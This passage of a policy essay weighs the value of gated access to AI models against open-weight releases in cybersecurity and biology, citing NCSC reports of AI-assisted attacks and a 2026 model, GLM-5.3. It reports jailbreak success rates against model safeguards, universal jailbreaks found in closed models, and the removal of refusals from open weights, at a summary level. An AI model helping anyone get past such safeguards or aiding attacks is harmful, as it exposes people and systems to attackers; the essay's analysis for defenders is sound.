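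The table may also be too optimistic about slow equipment because of the patch gap. Suppose the manufacturer publishes a fix after two months. An attacker who can work out the flaw from the fix doesn't have to wait for a model that could find it without the fix. The equipment could then be exposed for up to ten months instead of six. GLM-5.3 has worked out flaws from fixes only in Firefox, whose code is public, and the code for many devices isn't. But Mythos Preview did it with Windows, whose code isn't public either, so manufacturers shouldn't count on secret code to protect them for long.

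AI companies can do little about the lag, since it depends mostly on their competitors. Defenders can shorten the repair time, and a month saved there is worth at least as much as another month of lag. The blogger jyn similarly wrote in September that Glasswing and Daybreak were running out of time and that the remaining hard part was deploying the fixes. Owners who can't update equipment quickly can disconnect it from the internet, which protects it from remote attackers whatever models the attackers have.

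### What attackers were using in late 2026

For a while, the preparation seemed to be working. On September 22, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June and that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks.

Two months later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, 2026). According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), attackers were using tools that security testers had built to let AI agents carry out attacks, and powering them with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". One of these tools was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October.

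The timing of the rise fits the release of GLM-5.3 at the end of August, but that is weak evidence that the model caused it. The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, such as forgotten keys and unprotected interfaces, which hardly required a model like Mythos Preview. The NCSC thought the attackers' tools offered nothing that a typical attacker couldn't already get, although they were faster, cheaper and more thorough.

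The NCSC doesn't say whether open-weight models or resold accounts are more common. For routine attacks, open-weight models probably matter more in the long run, because no company can switch them off. AI companies can close a reseller's accounts, and identity checks make it harder to open thousands of new ones. Demand for resold access should also fall as free models improve. Some criminals still pay for it, which suggests they find hosted models better or more convenient, so account security still limits what they can get.

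Neither route requires an attacker to pass a trusted-access check, so a company could vet its security researchers perfectly and still prevent almost none of these attacks. The NCSC says good security practice would prevent nearly all of them, which supports Uren's view of where governments should put their effort.

But the NCSC's account is consistent with gates being useful against rarer attacks. If gates kept the newest abilities from attackers, most of the attacks the NCSC saw would still use old weaknesses. Attackers' current tools are also noisy and easy to detect, so a quieter attacker with a new exploit would be less likely to appear in its reports.

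### Biology has no patch

A gate can't provide the same kind of preparation time in biology. The human immune system can't be updated like software, and a new drug typically takes at least 10 years to develop, so a six-month head start would cover at most 5% of the process.

Vaccine development can be faster in an emergency. The first Covid-19 vaccines reached the public about a year after the virus appeared. Even at that speed, six months would be only about half the time needed, and developers could begin only once they knew which virus they were fighting. Defenders with early access to a biology model can't prepare a vaccine for every virus that someone might make.

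Some defenses, such as better ventilation, stocks of masks, and checks on orders for synthetic DNA, work against many pathogens. Governments and companies could make progress on these before open models catch up, but a lag of months would only give them time to start rebuilding ventilation systems or setting up nationwide monitoring for outbreaks.

A biology gate is therefore valuable mostly because it delays access to dangerous help. Until a capable open-weight model appears, fewer people could attempt an attack. Once one does, that protection ends, and the population may be almost as vulnerable as before. In cybersecurity, by contrast, the repairs that defenders made during the lag remain useful after the open model appears.

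This makes the decision to release a model's weights more important in biology than in security. A developer that finds its model dangerously helpful in biology would need to either keep the weights private or remove the ability itself before publishing them, since users can undo refusals. A short delay, like the 11 days Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights, would accomplish almost nothing.

It would be wrong to conclude that biology gates have already become moot, because nobody has a good estimate of the lag in biology.

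### What remains after an open model catches up

Once an open-weight model matches a gated one at a task, the gate no longer stops a determined attacker from doing that task, and the time it gave people to prepare has run out. Honest applicants still have to show ID and wait for approval, so the company should ask whether the check's remaining benefits justify the trouble.

A gate still lets the company see what its users do and connect misuse to a name. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for security-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and used the results to improve its detection of high-risk users. It couldn't have learned this from people who ran a model on their own machines. Careful criminals will leave for open-weight models, but not all criminals are careful. The OALABS attacker, for example, kept a resume with his full name on the same server as his attack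 files.

A company can also revoke a user's access to its hosted model, though that person can still fall back on a free one. If researchers find a way around the hosted model's safeguards, the company can fix the problem for all users at once. In tests by Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards.

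Anthropic was comparing its own product with a competitor's, so outside tests would be more convincing. Closed models can also have weak safeguards. The Next Web reported that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of requests, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. xAI and Google can fix those models, but Z.ai can't fix copies of GLM-5.3 that people have already downloaded.

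The third benefit is the lead that closed models still have in their newest abilities. It differs from task to task, so a company shouldn't treat security as a single ability. In results Axios reported in August, the open model GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, and beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed both on ExploitBench, which tests exploit writing. A check on ordinary bug-finding would therefore protect very little now, but a check on exploit writing still restricts access to models more capable than GLM-5.3 at that task. Anthropic opened bug-finding in source code to everyone a week after GLM-5.3's weights came out, although it gave a different reason.

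The lead is larger for long attacks on whole networks. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra completed AISI's Zero Energy simulation, which GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. GLM-5.3 is weaker than Sol at writing exploits, so an attacker using it would probably fail too. On December 1, after the Astra models' success, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). It told organizations to expose less of their systems to the internet and to install patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). If OpenAI's safeguards hold, only vetted customers can use the Astra models for such attacks, and defenders again have some months to prepare.
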